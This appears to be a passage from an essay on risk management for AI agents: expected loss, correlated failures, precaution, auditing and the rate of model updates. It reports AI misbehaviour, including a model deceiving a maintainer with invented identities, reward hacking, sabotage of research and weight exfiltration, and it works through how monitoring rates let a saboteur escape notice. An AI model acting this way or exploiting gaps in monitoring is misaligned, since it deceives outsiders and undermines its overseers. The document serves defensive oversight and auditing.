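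The formula can also leave out harm to people who never agreed to the risk. UK AISI's standard practice at the time of its incident was to leave internet access on during hacking exercises, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), but outsiders bore much of the risk. If customers bore $400,000 of the software company's $500,000 loss and the company counted only its own $100,000, it would value every precaution at a fifth of its true worth.

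Counting everyone's losses corrects the calculation but doesn't settle whether the company may impose them. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured with invented identities got nothing in return for the risk. Some harms also can't sensibly be given a price, and *R-BED* explicitly doesn't claim that they can. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating and regulating AI risk, notes that the same behaviour can harm some users much more than others. A leaked home address is a nuisance for most customers but could be extremely dangerous for someone hiding from a violent partner. For harms like this, the company should set a fixed limit instead of weighing each case. For example, it could prohibit agents from touching an outsider's systems without human approval, even when the expected loss is tiny.

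Agents that share a fault can cause the same average loss as agents that fail independently, but a much larger loss in a bad year. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a harmful event in a year. If they fail independently, the company can expect about one event a year and will hardly ever see more than five. If they all share one fault, it will probably see no events for centuries and then 1,000 in a single year, at a cost of $500 million.

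Choosing the best available model doesn't remove this problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that society can be worse off when everyone uses the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than each alternative. Using several models helps only partly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which five coding agents, running 23 models between them, wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many of the versions failed in the same places. Introducing updates gradually is a simpler precaution. If only 50 of the 1,000 agents get a new version in its first month, a fault in that version can cause at most 50 events before the company has a chance to notice.

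### The case for precaution, and tiny chances of vast harm

If a company keeps customer data from its AI agents and later learns that it was too cautious, it can grant access then, having lost some months of faster work. If it grants access and the data leaks, it can't undo the leak. So while the company is still learning how its agents behave, it has a reason to wait that an estimate of expected loss doesn't include. That reason is weaker when the effects of waiting are also hard to reverse, as they would be for a start-up that might lose its market to a faster competitor.

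Critics object that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. A consultant could claim that the company's agents have a one in a trillion chance each year of causing a billion billion dollars of harm. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so by the formula the company should pay up to that much to prevent it. If managers reply that the chance is smaller, the consultant can name a larger harm. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

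The company could ignore any chance of harm below some cut-off, such as one in a million, but the cut-off has to apply to the whole year's work and to all the agents together. If the company applied it to single actions, it would ignore agents that do harm once in ten million actions, even though those agents have about a 10 per cent chance of causing a $500,000 loss in a year. Even with a cut-off for the whole year's work, thousands of companies could each ignore a risk that is quite likely to cause harm at one of them.

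Another answer is that equally extreme stories support the opposite choice. For example, there might be a one-in-a-trillion chance that the agents find the software flaw that would otherwise have caused the catastrophe. Without evidence for either story, the company has no reason to base its decision on one of them. Schneier similarly complains that worst-case thinkers count only the dangers of acting.

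An operator's best response is to ask exactly how the harm would happen. Someone who worries about the backups can name the key, the account that holds it and the command that would delete the backups, and an engineer can check each step. The consultant can't name any of these. This approach can miss harms that nobody has thought of, so the company still needs some general precautions, such as logs and a way to stop the agents. These take little effort and are already worth having because of ordinary mistakes.

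The objection has more force against AI developers, who do plan for vast harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, considers model actions that could greatly raise the chance of later AI-caused catastrophes, for instance by half or more. Nobody has frequency data for such events, so a calculated expected loss would mean very little. Anthropic does describe specific routes to such harm, which is a good reason to guard those routes but a weaker reason to take very expensive measures such as a long pause. People can reasonably dispute those measures because the size of the risk is so uncertain.

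### Three deployments

A company could reasonably make different assumptions about different AI systems. The table compares a tool that summarises public text for staff, the software company's coding agents, and an agent that does AI research inside the company that develops it.

| | Summariser of public text | Coding agents | AI research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can affect | What staff believe | Code, test systems and, if limits fail, customer data | Safety research, training data and future models |
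| Misbehaviour to plan for | Honest mistakes and manipulation by outsiders | Those, plus reward hacking and reckless pursuit of a task | All of those, plus deliberate and concealed harm |
| Main precautions | No tools or keys, links to sources, spot checks | Sandbox, fictional data, separate backups, automated checks, approval for a short list of actions, practised shutdown | Those, plus monitoring of all activity, independent review of code and data, repeated experiments, outside review |
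| Usefulness of the expected-loss formula | Good | Good for choosing between measures, poor for ruinous losses | Poor |

Suppose the summariser produces 20,000 summaries a year, one in 500 is seriously wrong, and each bad one wastes $300 of somebody's time. The expected loss is $12,000 a year, enough to justify occasional spot checks but not a team of reviewers. Deliberate sabotage is hardly worth planning for, because the most the tool can do is mislead a reader who has the original text.

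This changes if another agent acts on the summaries automatically. The company should then assess the summariser and that agent as one system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's error can spread when others accept it as valid input, especially if the agents communicate in ordinary language and all run on the same model.

The coding agents need stronger limits because they can act, and the record of 2025 and 2026 gives good reason to expect recklessness and reward hacking. The evidence for concealed sabotage in ordinary coding is much weaker, and the company's limits on access already provide some protection against it. The company probably shouldn't pay for precautions needed only against sabotage, such as having two engineers read every line of code for hidden flaws.

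A developer has more reason to plan for sabotage when its agents do AI research. An agent could quietly do poor work on safety, hide flaws in code, or tamper with the data that trains its successor. The damage might appear only in a later model, after people had relied on the results. Limiting access isn't enough, because the agent needs much of its access to do its job. Anthropic didn't let Mythos Preview manage access controls, but acknowledged that the model still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company considered. It found no sign that the model had hidden goals.

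Whether such an agent would succeed depends greatly on how many harmful actions it has to take unnoticed. Suppose monitoring catches 10 per cent of harmful actions, independently of one another. An agent that needs 50 such actions to do serious damage has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of escaping notice throughout, while one that needs a single action has a 90 per cent chance. Anthropic similarly thinks that catching a fairly low share of attempts to plant flaws in code would probably prevent significant harm, whereas a single copy of the model running unmonitored could have serious consequences. Assuming independence makes monitoring look more effective than it would be, since a saboteur would favour the actions that monitoring tends to miss.

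A developer should put its strongest barriers in front of harm that takes only one successful attempt, such as copying a model's weights to an outside server. When harm would take many successful attempts, the developer can rely more on monitoring. For research results, the best check may be for people or an unrelated model to repeat the most important experiments, because no log will show that an agent didn't try its hardest.

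### What should tighten the assumption

Operators should reconsider how far to go when they adopt a new model, even if the vendor describes it as an improvement. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model at the time but still judged that it posed more risk than earlier ones, because it was more capable and people gave it more independence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints but slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks undetected, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, without the usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious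 requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It did at least as well as Opus 5 on prompt injection.

On 9 November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the third upgrade in about ten weeks. An operator that adopts every version needs a set of tests it can run in a day or two, or it will always be using a model it hasn't tested. It also has to replace tests that have become too easy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

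Wider access should also prompt a new calculation. Giving the coding agents an email account adds a source of untrusted text and a way to send data out. More work and longer unsupervised runs should prompt a new calculation too, even if the permissions stay the same. Doubling the number of actions doubles the expected loss. If a person reviews an agent's work every 1,000 steps instead of every 100, the agent is roughly ten times as likely to do something harmful before the next review, as long as the chance per step is small.

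An early incident can greatly change a reasonable estimate of the rate. Suppose the company considers its three rates equally likely and has a $500,000 event within the first month. The chance of that is under 1 per cent at the lowest rate, 8 per cent at the middle rate and 57 per cent at the highest. The company should now consider the highest rate about 86 per cent likely, and its expected yearly loss rises from $1.85 million to about $4.4 million.

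A company's response to an incident should also depend on whether anyone can explain it. If engineers trace a deletion to a key with too many permissions, reproduce it in a sandbox and show that a narrower key prevents it, the company can reasonably carry on with that fix. If nobody can explain why the agent acted as it did, the company doesn't know whether its other agents will do the same. It should then withdraw the access involved until somebody can explain the incident, even if the damage was small.

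### What could relax it

A year without incidents should reassure the company much less if its precautions were in place throughout. Suppose the company starts again from three equally likely rates, which give an expected loss of $1.85 million. After a clean year without precautions, it should lower that estimate to about $180,000. If a barrier that stops 90 per cent of harmful events was working all year, the company should lower its estimate of the loss without the barrier only to about $1 million, because even fairly dangerous agents would often have a clean year with the barrier in place.

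Records of what a barrier stopped are better evidence about whether to remove it than a year without incidents. If agents tried to open the customer database 30 times and the permission check refused every time, the year without incidents is a reason to keep the check. If they never tried, even though they were often stuck on tasks that the data would have helped with, the company has some reason to relax the check. This evidence applies mainly to the model version that produced it.

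The company can also relax a precaution when another change makes it unnecessary. For instance, once the agents use fictional customer records, nobody needs to approve every test that reads them. The company should first remove checks that duplicate others and are easy to restore, and leave those that protect against irreversible harm until last. It can see what changes by removing one check at a time, for one team and for a fixed period. The check should return automatically at the end of that period unless someone renews the decision.

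### What an auditor should ask to see

A policy can describe a safeguard that doesn't work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosures, notes that one of Anthropic's safety classifiers had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. Gekker and colleagues therefore want auditors to test what an organisation has actually built, and to keep auditing separate from selling advice. They also call for research into whether organisations that do well in audits have fewer incidents, which nobody has yet established.

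Even preparing for an outside review can reveal problems. While assembling records for METR, Anthropic staff found the transcripts that the July search had missed (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A review based only on documents would have been less likely to find them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing.

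METR had extensive non-public data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An auditor's report should state what access the auditor had and who could change the text.

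An auditor of the software company could ask for the following evidence, and should count a safeguard as missing if the company can produce only a document that describes it:

- **Shutdown:** a rehearsal at a time the auditor chooses, showing who gave the order, how long it took and what was still running afterwards.
- **Access:** a live login with an agent's own account, listing everything it can open or change, including its own permissions.
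- **Isolation:** an attempt to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, made while the auditor watches.
- **Recovery:** a timed restoration of the database from a backup that the agents can't reach.
- **Detection:** a harmless imitation of a prohibited action, with the alert it raised and the time before a person responded.
- **Records:** a few changes that the auditor picks from the live database, each traced back to the agent, the request and the approval.
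- **Human approval:** the share of planted dangerous requests that reviewers refused.
- **Incidents:** the full list of incidents and near misses, the method and coverage of the search that found them, and the status of any that nobody could explain.
- **New versions:** the date of the last model change and the results of the tests that staff repeated before granting access.
- **The decision itself:** the rate, the loss per event and the number of actions that managers assumed, whose losses they counted, and what they changed after the last incident.
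- **Relaxed precautions:** one check that the company removed, the evidence for removing it, and a demonstration that staff can restore it.
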